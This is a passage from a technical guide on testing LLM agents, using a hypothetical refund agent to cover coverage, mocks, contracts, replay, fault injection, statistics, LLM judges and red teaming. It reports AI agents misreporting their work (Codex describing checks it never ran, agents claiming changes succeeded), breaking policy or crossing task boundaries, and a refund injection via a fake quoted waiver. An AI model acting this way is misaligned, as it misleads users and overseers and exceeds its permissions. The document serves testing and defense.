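| SWE-agent | 90 | 44.8% | 44.2% | 24.1% |
| Browser Use | 869 | 28.3% | 25.5% | 25.2% |
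| PR-Agent | 478 | 27.1% | 25.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT Researcher | 47 | 10.7% | 11.5% | 4.5% |
| RD-Agent | 75 | 5.4% | 6.7% | 3.6% |

Line coverage ranges from 5% to 93%, so the average is a poor guide to any one project. The number of tests doesn't explain the differences well. OpenClaw has four times as many tests as Kimi Code and much lower coverage, although it is also about five times as large. Xiong and colleagues attribute Kimi Code's higher coverage to its reusable helpers, which build valid mocked replies and scripted exchanges. Testers can use them to reach code deep inside the harness without assembling every piece by hand. OpenClaw also has many mocks, but its developers wrote them one at a time for particular tests.

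The researchers also sampled 700 decisions in this code and found that the tests reached only half of them. Rules that allow or forbid an action, such as the refund agent's limit, had the highest share fully tested, at 15 of 30. Only 9 of 51 decisions about recovering from errors were fully tested, although mocked errors are well suited to testing them.

### Generating the missing tests

Xiong and colleagues then built HarnessTester, a program that uses a language model to write tests for the uncovered code. Unlike general-purpose test generators, it gives the model guidance on the harness's *contracts*, meaning the data formats and sequences of calls that one part requires from another. The model can also look up the relevant definitions in the code. After two hours on each project, the new tests had raised line coverage of the model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points.

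The researchers tried HarnessTester on 250 real bugs that developers had already fixed and that no existing test had exposed. Each test generator received the location of the bug but not its description or the fix. A detection counted if the new test failed on the old version, passed on the repaired version and held up under manual review. HarnessTester's tests detected 43 bugs, against 2 for the best general-purpose generators. Without the support for contracts, they detected only 15, which suggests that realistic mocks matter a great deal. Total generation costs were $1.80 per detected bug. But even with the locations given, the tests missed 207 of the 250 bugs, so a team still needs to write its own cases.

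In current versions of the agents, the generated tests exposed 122 bugs, of which 88 were previously unknown. Developers had confirmed 69 of the 88 by the time the researchers submitted the paper. Another 11 were in Roo Code, whose archived project page no longer accepted reports. One confirmed bug, in Browser Use, left secrets readable in the agent's saved history if they were in a nested list. A test that put the secret in a simple text field would have passed.

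Even complete coverage of the harness would reveal little about the model's behaviour. A coverage tool counts a call to the model as covered even if the reply is mocked, and a prompt as covered once the program loads it. Deleting "do not refund used items" from the refund agent's prompt would change neither line nor branch coverage. When Kahani and Bagherzadeh erased all of an agent's instructions, their three ordinary test suites detected 27–38% of the detectable cases, even though the suites used a live model. *AgentAssay* (2026) proposes separate mutation scores for an agent's prompt, tools, model and context, which would show a team which of these its test cases cover poorly.

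### Evaluating one component with live calls

Badagi and colleagues advise teams to give every prompt its own set of test cases, with normal, borderline, ambiguous and unsafe requests and attempts to override the instructions. Their example is a prompt that turns requests into charts. "Show monthly sales for 2024" should produce a line chart, "Sales data" a request for clarification, and "Give me user passwords" a refusal.

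The team sets a minimum score before running the evaluation. It also keeps every case that has failed, because a new version of the model may undo the repair. Since the model's replies vary, the team should run each case several times.

The document search needs different scores. *Precision* is the share of returned passages that are relevant. *Recall* is the share of all relevant passages that the search returned. Suppose a customer wants to return opened headphones that she bought in a sale 20 days ago. An employee marks four passages of the shop's policy as necessary for a correct answer: the 30-day limit, the rule on opened electronics, the need for a receipt, and a rule that sale items qualify only for store credit.

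The search returns five passages. Three are the 30-day limit, the rule on opened electronics and the need for a receipt. The others are a page about delivery times and last year's returns policy. The scores are:

- Precision = 3 relevant passages returned ÷ 5 passages returned = 60%
- Recall = 3 relevant passages returned ÷ 4 relevant passages in the policy = 75%

The search missed the passage about sale items, so the agent may well promise a cash refund that the policy forbids. If engineers widened the search to return eight passages, including all four that matter, recall would rise to 100% and precision would fall to 50%. The model would then have more irrelevant text to read, which can make its answers vague. Badagi and colleagues allow more flexibility on precision than on recall, because a model cannot use information it never received.

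Precision also gives every irrelevant passage the same weight. The page about delivery times is probably harmless, but last year's policy could lead directly to a wrong refund. The team should therefore add an exact test that the search never returns a withdrawn document.

To evaluate tool choice, testers write requests for which only one tool is right and count how often the model selects it. For example, "Where is my parcel?" should lead to the order lookup. Testers should also record which wrong tool the model selects, because an unnecessary lookup wastes a little time but an unnecessary refund costs the shop money. Badagi and colleagues advise scoring the choice of tool separately from the values the model passes to it, since the two can fail independently and need different fixes.

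A safety classifier separates attacks from harmless messages. Testers need to measure both the share of attacks it blocks or flags and the share of harmless messages it blocks. Badagi and colleagues suggest the first measure, but a classifier that blocked every message would score 100% on it. If the shop receives 10,000 messages, 10 of which are attacks, a classifier that blocks 90% of attacks and 2% of harmless messages will block 9 attacks and about 200 harmless messages.

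### What a pass supports

A passing exact test supports only the claim that this version of the code gives the right result on this case. If the test uses a mock, the claim also depends on the real model or service behaving like the mock. A component evaluation supports the claim that one component, with one version of the model, reached a certain score on a certain set of cases. Neither result establishes that the parts fit together, so the refund agent could pass every check described so far and still confuse cents with dollars.

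Mocks can stop resembling the components they replace without any test failing. If a model's provider changes the format of its replies, tests that use a mock in the old format will still pass. Mocks may also be wrong from the start, especially if an AI system wrote them. Ning and colleagues removed the mocks from 165 sets of Java and Python tests and had language models and coding agents write replacements. In Python, about 86% of test cases passed with the coding agents' mocks. But the mocks' prepared replies matched the reference versions poorly, with an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 49%. Some of the differences may have been harmless, since the scoring compared replies field by field. Even so, a passing test was weak evidence that its mock was realistic.

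*ClawsBench* (2026) shows one way to catch inaccurate mocks. Its researchers built mock versions of five office services, including Gmail and Slack, and found 11 recurring kinds of bug by comparing the mocks' responses with recorded responses from real accounts. The refund agent's team could likewise save some real model replies after each update and check that its mocks still have the same structure.

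Teams also mistakenly use an LLM judge where an assertion would do, for example to check that a refund amount is a valid number. When a judge is needed, Badagi and colleagues recommend that each rubric cover only one quality, because a rubric that combines several produces inconsistent scores and makes it hard to tell which quality was lacking.

An average can hide one failing prompt. Suppose the refund agent grows to five prompts, each with 100 test cases. After a model update, four of the prompts improve from 94 passes to 97, while the prompt that screens for fraud falls from 96 to 84. The average stays at 94.4%, but the fraud screen now fails four times as many cases. Each prompt therefore needs its own score and minimum, and a failure that the shop can never accept should block the update whatever the average is.

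## Checking the parts joined together

Integration tests check the connections between parts that already work alone. In an agent, the least predictable connection is between the model and the harness.

### Bugs between the model and the harness

The 255 bug reports that Chen and colleagues studied in July 2026 also show how users experience failures at this connection. The researchers started with all 32,373 issues from the public trackers of the two coding agents and two toolkits. They discarded issues that did not report a bug, could not have involved a model call or had attracted little discussion. They read the remaining 3,037, of which the 255 reports made up 8.4%.

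| What the user saw | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error: a fluent but wrong result | 108 | Codex described checks it had made in a browser's developer tools, but the log held no such tool calls |
| Crash | 71 | A LangChain agent replied in ordinary conversation, and the harness could not find the next action in it |
| Error message in place of a reply | 34 | CrewAI displayed a raw Python error |
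| Retry loop | 33 | Gemini-CLI kept trying to replace text that was not in the file |
| Hang | 9 | Codex stopped a command that had timed out, then waited for ever on a process the command had started |

The previous section counted most of the replies that triggered these bugs, such as unusable arguments and ignored instructions. The others were 23 valid actions that the harness could not carry out or end properly, 20 invented claims and 11 cases where the conversation grew too long.

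How the harness handles a bad reply largely determines what the user sees. Of the 12 LangChain reports in which the model sent an argument the harness could not use, 11 described a crash. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model for another attempt, and 13 of its 29 reports described a retry loop. Testing the model or the tool alone would not reveal either outcome.

Developers and users often could not agree on what to repair. Developers merged a change to the harness in 62 of the 255 cases, blamed the model in 39, and joined the discussion without settling on either in another 116. Replaying the model's reply through the harness can at least show whether the harness could have handled it.

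### Contract tests

A *contract* states what one part sends another and what it gets back. For a tool, it covers the arguments, the fields of the result and how the tool reports an error. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, covers part of the contract. It lets a tool publish an output schema, a machine-readable description that the tool's structured results must match.

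To test the contract, an engineer has the real harness build a request and confirms that the tool accepts it. The engineer then compares the tool's replies, including errors, with the schema, and checks that the harness passes the information in them to whatever uses it next.

That final check matters because a valid reply can lose information inside the harness. In *Localizing Post-Wire Semantic Changes in MCP Agent Frameworks*, Patodiya (2026) passed 18 prepared tool results through four agent frameworks without calling a model. In 13 cases, a structured value, an error status or content such as a link did not arrive in the form the contract required. Google's framework met every main requirement, while the other three each had at least one problem.

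Some values survived as text but not in the separate field where a program would look for them. Parsing the text recovered more values but also produced wrong ones, including values for fields the tool never sent. A contract therefore has to specify which part will read the result and how. Patodiya designed the cases to expose differences, so the count is not an estimate of how often such losses happen in real use.

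A schema would also miss the refund agent's confusion between cents and dollars, so the field's name in the contract should include the unit, as in "price_cents".

Contracts can also go out of date, so a request may use an obsolete version. *ToolContractGate* (2026) describes this fault and three others, in which a request omits a required field, cites the contract for opening a ticket but names the tool for closing one, or has stronger side effects than the contract permits. Software can detect all four by comparing the request with the approved contract.

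A change in a tool's behaviour is harder to detect when its description stays the same. According to *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026), a call can still match its schema after a new release changes where data goes or who can see it. MCP's version number doesn't help because it identifies the version of the protocol, not the tool. The refund agent's team should therefore run the real payment tool against a test account after each release and check the account balance as well as the reply.

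### Traces and assertions

Contract tests cover one exchange at a time. To check a sequence of exchanges, Kohl and colleagues record traces with OpenTelemetry, an open standard for logging what a program does. Each user message and the agent's response form one trace. Within the trace, every model call, tool call or use of memory is a *span*, which stores its name, start and end times, and details such as the arguments. Traces from the same conversation share a conversation number.

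A test can use scripted replies from a mocked model to bring a conversation to the point it needs to check. It then runs the parts under test and uses *assertions* to compare the spans with what should have happened. An assertion is a line of code that stops the test if a condition is false, so an automated release process can block a faulty version without anyone reading the transcript.

In one test of BMW's driver assistant, a customer gives a new phone number. The test passes only if the agent calls the tool that fetches the customer's record and the tool that updates it, with the right customer number and the new phone number. One test of the agent that diagnoses cloud failures checks that it reads the system's architecture before the logs, because many cloud services produce similar error messages. Another uses mocked tools that return the symptoms of a changed network rule, so engineers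 don't have to set up a broken cloud account.

These case studies show that the method is practical for two quite different agents. But the evaluation was only qualitative, and Kohl and colleagues do not count the faults that the tests caught or missed.

For the refund agent, a few assertions cover the main sequence:

```
lookups = trace.calls("look_up_order")
refunds = trace.calls("pay_refund")
assert len(lookups) == 1 and len(refunds) == 1
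assert lookups[0].end < refunds[0].start
assert lookups[0].order == refunds[0].order
```

Asserting only that the trace includes a refund would be too weak, because a trace with two refunds would pass. A test that required a policy search before the order lookup would be too strict, because the agent can do a good job in either sequence.

### Record and replay

Writing realistic replies for a long conversation by hand is tedious, so Block records them. In recording mode, its agent uses real tools and a real model. The test software saves all tool inputs and outputs, and stores each model reply in a file under a *hash* of the input messages, a short code calculated from their text. In playback mode, the software calculates the hash again and returns the matching reply. Assertions then check the sequence of tool calls.

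A replayed test keeps using the old model's replies after the provider releases a new model. Block accepts this because the test is meant to check its own code against some reasonable model output. But if the new model starts choosing the wrong tool, every replayed test will still pass. A change to the standing instructions can also go undetected if the hash leaves them out, because the altered prompt will still retrieve the old reply. Engineers should include the instructions, the tool descriptions and the model version in the hash, so that a change to any of them forces a new recording.

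Recorded tool responses are also not enough if the agent makes different calls, as *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out, so the test needs a rule for calls that match no recording. For a regression test of ordinary code, the safest rule is to fail the test. An experiment with a live model might send the call to a simulated tool, provided the simulation starts from the same state each time.

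Replaying every model and tool reply also cannot show whether a fix to a tool works, because the tool's code never runs. Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, recorded six failures of small agents, including one that used an order number as the amount of a refund. Full replay returned the same unsafe result with or without the fix. Their alternative, *cut-point replay*, takes the model's original request from the recording and runs the current version of the tool on it. This test failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired code for all six incidents.

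The researchers then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools. Cut-point tests detected 51 of them and full replay detected none. No undetected change let the original unsafe action through, but 110 could not have affected any test built from these recordings, because each recording contains only one input. For example, a test built from a $900 refund gives the same result whether the limit is $200 or $250. The incidents were also simple and used a simulated model, so the study is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for any detection rate.

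### Deliberate faults

Most recordings capture tools that work. In *fault injection*, testers make a tool fail on purpose to see how the rest of the system responds. *AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of one fault. The software records a clean run, then runs the agent again with one tool response altered and the rest unchanged. If the agent departs from the recorded path, its new calls go to the real tools. The developer then adds a fix and repeats the run with the same fault.

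The 120 scenarios cover 12 kinds of fault, and the five agents tested passed between 77 and 105 of them. All five did worst when a tool returned bad data without an error. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three agents presented the old figure as current. For the weakest agent, automatic retries raised the pass rate for timeouts from 3 in 10 to 10 in 10, but no fix raised the rate for stale data above about 4 in 10.

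*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found the same weakness in 1,920 trials with six models. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. Instructing agents to check every result made no clear difference. The models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so stronger models may well do better, but a team should not assume that such an instruction will prevent these failures.

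The trials also show why one clean run is a poor baseline. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. After a timeout the rate was 59.6%, within the normal variation. The rate fell clearly, to 39.9%, only when a tool disappeared. A tester who expected every faulted run to match its clean run would have blamed the timeout for differences that also occur without one.

Testers also need to know when the agent could have discovered the fault. In an airline example from *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves it unchanged. One agent reads the unchanged reservation before telling the customer that the change succeeded, and another reads it only afterwards. Both mislead the customer, but the first ignored evidence it already had, while the second needed to check sooner. Of the 44 runs in which an agent relied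 on a false value and contradicting evidence appeared, the evidence came before the agent first used the affected information in only 17.

A team can use its own incident reports as a starting point for a realistic mixture of faults. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) examined 57,240 discussions from 1,774 MCP projects. Among the failures used in the study, 71% were explicit errors, 19% were wrong or malformed results and 10% were delays or missing replies. When the researchers injected faults in these proportions, agents still completed more than 90% of their runs, but the average quality score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. A test that checked only whether the agent finished would have missed most of this drop in quality.

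### A refund with a faulty order lookup

The refund agent's team can combine these methods in one test. A customer reports that a kettle arrived cracked, and the request passes through the policy search, the order lookup, the approval rule and the refund tool. The testers record a clean run, then replay it, changing only the price in the lookup's reply from $48 to $148. The "amount charged" field in the same reply stays at $48.

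| Part | Clean run | Run with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Policy search | Finds that damaged goods qualify for a refund | The same |
| Order lookup | Price $48, amount charged $48 | Price $148, amount charged $48 |
| Approval rule | Allows $48 | Allows $148, which is below $200 |
| Refund tool | Pays $48 | Pays $148 |

The last two rows of the faulted run show what happens if the model copies the price. The approval rule and the refund tool both work correctly. The schema check passes, and so do the earlier assertions about the number of calls, their sequence and the order number. The test needs one more assertion, which compares the payment with the amount charged:

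```
assert refunds[0].amount <= lookups[0].amount_charged
```

The team should run the test in two ways. The first uses a mocked model that copies whatever price the lookup returns, so every run tests whether the harness would stop the payment. The second runs the real model perhaps 50 times to measure how often it notices the discrepancy. The real model has the evidence before it pays, so any payment of $148 counts as a failure to use that evidence.

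The repair belongs in the harness, which can compare every refund with the amount charged and hold any that exceeds it. The team then repeats the fault and confirms that the payment tool receives no call. It also repeats the clean run, since a careless repair could block the correct refund of $48.

### Handoffs between agents

When one agent passes work to another, the message between them needs a contract too. Chen and colleagues describe a Codex failure involving a coordinating agent and a sub-agent it had started. The harness gave the sub-agent a copy of the coordinator's conversation and an instruction to treat the next message as its task. The sub-agent ignored the instruction, acted as a second coordinator and tried to start sub-agents of its own.

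A handoff test should check the message and the response to it separately. An exact test can confirm that the harness puts the task, the relevant facts, the work already done and the limits on what the receiver may do into the message. To test the response, engineers can mock a receiver that tries to start another agent and confirm that the harness refuses. They also need to run the real model repeatedly to measure how often it misunderstands the message.

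If the shop adds an agent for delivery complaints, for example, a test could have the refund agent pay the customer $48 for the kettle and then hand them over to the new agent. The handover message must mention the payment, and the new agent must not compensate the customer again for the same damage.

The same test applies when an agent hands work to itself. In another Codex report, the harness shortened a long conversation to save space and left out the files the agent had already edited. The agent then started again with a new plan. A test can shorten a recorded conversation and check that the completed steps are still there.

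Ma and colleagues propose making such checks easier by replacing free text between agents with typed messages. Each would carry a conversation number, the model version and, in a reply, a reference to the request it answers. Tests could then check fields exactly and replay whole exchanges. Ma and colleagues say the format still needs validation in practice.

### A serving fault that looked like a worse model

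Some connections lie outside the control of the team that builds an agent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes faults in the company's servers that made Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, the system began sending some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how traffic was distributed made the problem much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people using Claude Code had at least one message misrouted.

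Two more bugs appeared in late August. A faulty setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious mistakes into code. Separately, engineers rewrote the code that chooses each token and removed an old workaround they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most likely token.

Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. The evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations, and the overlapping bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Engineers did not immediately connect the surge of complaints on 29 August with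 that day's traffic change. They deployed the routing fix on 4 September, a month after the bug began.

Afterwards, Anthropic developed evaluations that more reliably tell working versions from broken ones, and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the live system, where a routing fault would show up, and to build better tools for investigating users' reports. A customer such as the shop cannot inspect the provider's servers, but it can send the same small set of requests to the live model every day and investigate if the results get worse.

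### Why ten reliable steps may not make a reliable task

Suppose a task takes ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time. If the failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one step makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all ten succeed is:

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904, or about 90%

Failures often share a cause, however. If all ten steps depend on the same database and fail only when it is down, they fail together, and 99% of tasks succeed. If no two steps ever fail on the same task, 90% succeed. An assessor cannot tell from the individual rates alone where in this range a system lies.

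Shared causes also make retries less useful. If failures were independent, a second attempt at a step that succeeds 99% of the time would raise its success rate to 99.99%. But 91% of the failures that Iannillo and colleagues used were permanent, so a second attempt would fail too. They warn that public bug reports overrepresent permanent failures, but even a much smaller share would keep the success rate below 99.99%.

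In Anthropic's routing fault, follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. At the worst hour's misrouting rate of 16%, if each message were routed independently, only about 17% of ten-message conversations would have no misrouted messages (0.84¹⁰ ≈ 0.17). If every follow-up went to the same server as the first message, 84% of conversations would have none, and the other 16% would have all ten messages misrouted. The average share of misrouted messages is the same in both cases, but the second concentrates the harm on fewer people.

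The multiplication also assumes that a task succeeds exactly when all its steps do. An agent can recover from a failed step, which makes the true success rate higher. It can also complete every step and still get the task wrong, for example by refunding $150 for a $1.50 part. And a step that succeeds 99% of the time on clean test inputs may do worse late in a long conversation. Multiplying the rates gives an early warning that small failure rates add up, but the actual rate can only be measured by running whole tasks.

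## Measuring what the whole system does

Running the system on whole tasks gives a success rate, such as 180 successes in 200 refund requests. How useful this rate is to the shop depends largely on what the team decides before the first run: what to claim, which requests to sample, what counts as success and what rate is good enough.

### From a claim to a set of runs

The team first writes down the claim it wants to support. For the refund agent, the claim might be that "on requests like those of the past three months, this version reaches the correct outcome at least 85% of the time, and it never pays more than $200 without approval." IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, includes setting thresholds in its first step, before any testing. If the team waits until it has seen a score of 83%, it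 will be tempted to set the threshold at 80%.

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends two kinds of threshold. Some failures, such as an unapproved payment above $200, are unacceptable whatever the overall score, and the team must fix and retest each one it finds. When there is no obvious absolute figure, the team can compare the system with its previous version or with people doing the same work. For example, the shop could check how often its own employees got refunds right.

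The rules also need one clear meaning. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) audited two parts of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers under a written policy. Some of the policies had gaps, ambiguities or contradictions, so more than one action was defensible but only one earned marks. These tasks lowered models' scores in different ways and made every model less consistent between runs. If the shop accepts returns "within 30 days", it has to decide whether the period starts at purchase or delivery before anyone writes the correct answers.

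Next, the team draws a random sample of requests from the shop's records, so that each kind of request appears about as often as it does in practice. The sample should include requests the agent ought to refuse. Rare but costly cases belong in a separate set with its own score, because adding them to the random sample would change what the rate means. IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. These are rules of thumb for covering a topic and don't guarantee a precise rate.

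Singapore AISI advises evaluators to access the system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, but without connecting it to live services. The refund agent would therefore pay into a test account. The team should also reset the orders and the account before every run, since a refund left over from one run could make the next run fail.

### Scoring the outcome and the trajectory

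Each run needs two scores, one for its result and one for the steps that led there. *AutoOntologyBench* (2026) offers a simple format. Its first score records whether the task succeeded. Its second counts a success only if no forbidden action took effect, so a blocked attempt is logged but does not lower the score. Suppose 180 of the refund agent's 200 runs end correctly, but in 12 of those the agent pays before checking the customer's identity. The team would report that 90% of runs ended correctly and 84% did so without breaking a rule.

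The number of violations an outcome score misses depends on which rules the team counts. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 τ²-bench runs in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a perfect outcome score, and found at least one procedural violation in 48. The most frequent violation across all the model's runs, however, was sending the customer text and calling a tool in the same message, which is usually harmless. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) checked 1,368 retail runs for more serious breaches. Agents opened product information before verifying the customer's identity in only 17 runs, but 13 of those still earned full marks.

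An agent can also break a rule without gaining anything. *ScopeBench* (2026) gave agents tasks with a stated boundary and placed a hidden marker where they could reach it only by crossing that boundary. A mechanical check that looked for the marker in the agents' answers missed 331 of 558 violations. A language model found those 331 by reading the agents' trajectories. For 46 of them, the marker appears in the trajectory, which proves that the agent crossed the boundary. The other 285 depend on the model's judgement.

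The right trajectory measure depends on how much freedom the agent has. Singapore AISI recommends checking the exact sequence of tool calls when the workflow is fixed, and milestones when several routes are acceptable. For the refund agent, the milestones before payment could be verifying the customer, finding the matching order and finding a policy passage that supports the decision, in any sequence.

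### The uncertainty in a success rate

If the team repeated its 200 runs, it would probably not get exactly 180 successes again. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. The Wilson interval, which *AgentAssay* uses, suits rates near 0% or 100% better than the simplest textbook formula does:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 180 successes in 200 runs, p = 0.9 and the formula becomes:

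(0.9096 ± 0.0427) ÷ 1.0192 = 0.851 to 0.934

The agent's true success rate on such requests is therefore plausibly between 85% and 93%. *AgentAssay* turns this interval into one of three verdicts. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the threshold and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive. With a threshold of 85%, the refund agent just passes, and one more failed run would have made the result inconclusive. If it had succeeded in 45 of 50 runs, its success rate would also be 90%, but the interval would run from 79% to 96%, so the result would be inconclusive and the team would need more evidence. The team should not keep adding runs until the agent passes, because repeated checking raises the chance of a lucky pass unless the statistical method allows for it.

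The formula assumes independent runs, such as one run on each of 200 randomly chosen requests. Suppose the team instead runs 20 requests ten times each, and the agent always succeeds on 18 of them and always fails on two. The total is still 180 out of 200, but the team has learned about only 20 requests. Counting each request once, as 18 successes in 20, gives an interval from 70% to 97%.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses 90 tasks, each run 24 times with different models and safeguards. Im calculated uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, which gave an interval of 49.6% to 62.7% for one main result, an agreement rate. Treating all 2,160 runs as independent would have given an interval of about 54% to 58%, less than a third as wide.

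Running each request several times does have another use, which is to measure consistency. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on a request and its runs are independent, the chance that eight runs all succeed is:

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%

Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they succeed. One might have a 90% chance of success on every request, while another always succeeds on 90% of requests and always fails on the rest. If each request is run eight times, the first agent succeeds in all eight runs on 43% of requests and the second on 90%. The second agent is also easier to manage, because its failures may share a recognisable feature, such as a discount code, and the shop can send those requests to an employee. The first agent may fail on any request. To tell the two apart, the team needs the results for each request as well as the average.

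### How many runs detect a regression

Suppose a change to the prompt lowers the refund agent's success rate from 90% to 80%. The team has to choose a false-alarm rate and a power before it can work out how many runs it needs to detect the fall. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the test will wrongly report a fall in one of 20 comparisons where nothing has changed. With 90% power, it will detect a real fall of this size nine times in ten. Since only a fall matters, a one-sided test is enough, and the corresponding z values are 1.645 and 1.282.

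If the 90% is a fixed requirement, or the team has measured it so often that its own uncertainty is negligible, only the new version needs runs:

n = [(1.645 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 1.282 × √(0.8 × 0.2)) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)]² ≈ 101

If the team must measure both versions, chance affects both rates, and each version needs about twice as many runs. *AgentAssay* gives the formula:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 − 0.8)² ≈ 214

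The comparison therefore takes about 428 runs in total. With only 50 runs per version, the test would miss the fall about 60% of the time. Smaller falls need many more runs, about 745 per version for a fall from 90% to 85%.

These figures cover one comparison. A team that tests 20 separate kinds of request, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). Engineers soon learn to ignore alarms that are so often false. *AgentAssay* corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence from each comparison as the number of comparisons grows.

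### Checking an LLM judge against people

Teams can use code to check whether a payment is in the database, but not whether the agent explained a refusal clearly. They often use an LLM judge for qualities like this. IMDA warns that such judges can be inconsistent or biased towards longer answers, and can share the weaknesses of the system they judge. It recommends that experts check a sample of the verdicts.

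A sound check of the judge starts with two people labelling the same runs independently, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They resolve their disagreements, and the team compares the judge's verdicts with the agreed labels. The sample needs plenty of failed runs, because when failures are rare, overall agreement can be high even if the judge misses most of them. If people mark 90 of 100 refund runs as correct and 10 as wrong, and the judge passes all 90 good runs and eight of the bad ones, it agrees with the people 92% of the time but catches only two of the 10 failures. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.31 in this example.

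Im's experiment found errors of this kind. Agents built on two older models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, handled airline and retail requests from τ²-bench, and a GPT-4.1 mini judge read each transcript without the policy or the correct answer. When it judged the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one, on only 56.2% of runs. Taking a majority of three verdicts, as Block does, would hardly help such a judge, because voting removes random variation and this judge repeats its mistakes.

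Two people then labelled 120 of the runs. Weighted to represent the whole experiment, their labels imply that the judge passed about 40% of the runs they considered wrong and failed only 2% of those they considered correct. In 11 runs the agent had changed the database when the policy forbade it, for example by cancelling a reservation. The judge passed all 11, even when the policy was added to its instructions. The strongest judge tested passed six of them without the policy. With the policy, it failed all 11 but also failed most of the correct runs.

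A simple rule caught all 11 runs by checking only whether the task called for a database change and whether one occurred. This result was guaranteed, because Im counted a run among the 11 only if it contained an unexpected change. Even so, a team doesn't need a judge to detect a forbidden action that leaves a record. Eleven cases are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely, and Im was one of the two people who labelled them.

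Judges do much better in some other recent studies. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a judge and human annotators agreed on 95.7% of individual criteria for phone-using agents, with a kappa of 0.89. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with people on 90.5% of 4,390 rubric decisions about agents recovering from errors. These judges answered many narrow questions, while Im's gave one verdict on a whole run. That difference probably explains part of the gap, but the models and tasks differed too.

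People also disagree with one another, so a judge's agreement with people needs to be compared with people's agreement with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, and pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time. In Im's study, the two people judging whether the agent had complied with policy at first agreed so little (kappa 0.31, even after a meeting to align their criteria) that no automatic method could have matched both.

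Human baselines often favour the judge because researchers compare the judge with the median of several people's ratings, which is steadier than any one person's, but compare people with one another individually. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) held out one person at a time and compared that person with the median of the others on three software tasks: summarising code, describing changes to code and rating how readable code is. The best judge from each original study fell below this human baseline overall. Using Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5 as the judge did not consistently improve the results.

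A confidence interval doesn't include the judge's errors. Suppose the refund agent really succeeds 80% of the time, and its judge passes 99% of good runs and 60% of bad ones. The measured rate will be:

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.6 ≈ 0.91

Thousands of runs would give a narrow interval around 91%, but the true rate would be far outside it. The team should therefore publish the judge's two error rates with the score and measure them again whenever it changes the judge's model or rubric.

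### Red teaming and alignment audits

A sampled task set covers the requests the team expects. *Red teaming* is a search for weaknesses in which people or other AI systems adapt each attempt based on the last. IMDA recommends it for blind spots that a fixed set of prompts cannot cover, and for long conversations where the system may become less careful. IMDA also counts testing with harmless inputs, such as confusing requests from well-meaning users, as red teaming.

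A tester might try 300 times to get an improper refund from an agent and succeed once, getting $120 back for a used pair of shoes by including a fake quotation from an earlier email that says a manager has already waived the returns policy. That one success shows that the weakness exists, which is enough reason to fix it. But the agent's failure rate is not 1 in 300, because the tester chose the attempts to cause trouble, and a fraudster who learned the trick could use it every time.

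A search for weaknesses is harder to interpret when it finds none. Its value depends on the testers' skill, time and access, so a report that they "found no serious problems" should include those details. Once testers find a weakness, the team can write variations on the attack and run each one many times to measure how often the attack succeeds before and after the repair.

*Alignment audits* look for unwanted tendencies in a model, such as deceiving users, helping with misuse or taking risky actions that nobody requested. Developers often publish the results in a *system card*, a report on a new model. *Section 4a*, an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes Anthropic's main automated audit as 2,300 sessions across about 1,150 scenarios, with real software tools in a sandbox. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, was better than Sonnet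 4.6 at resisting misuse and avoiding unrequested risky actions, with a few small regressions.

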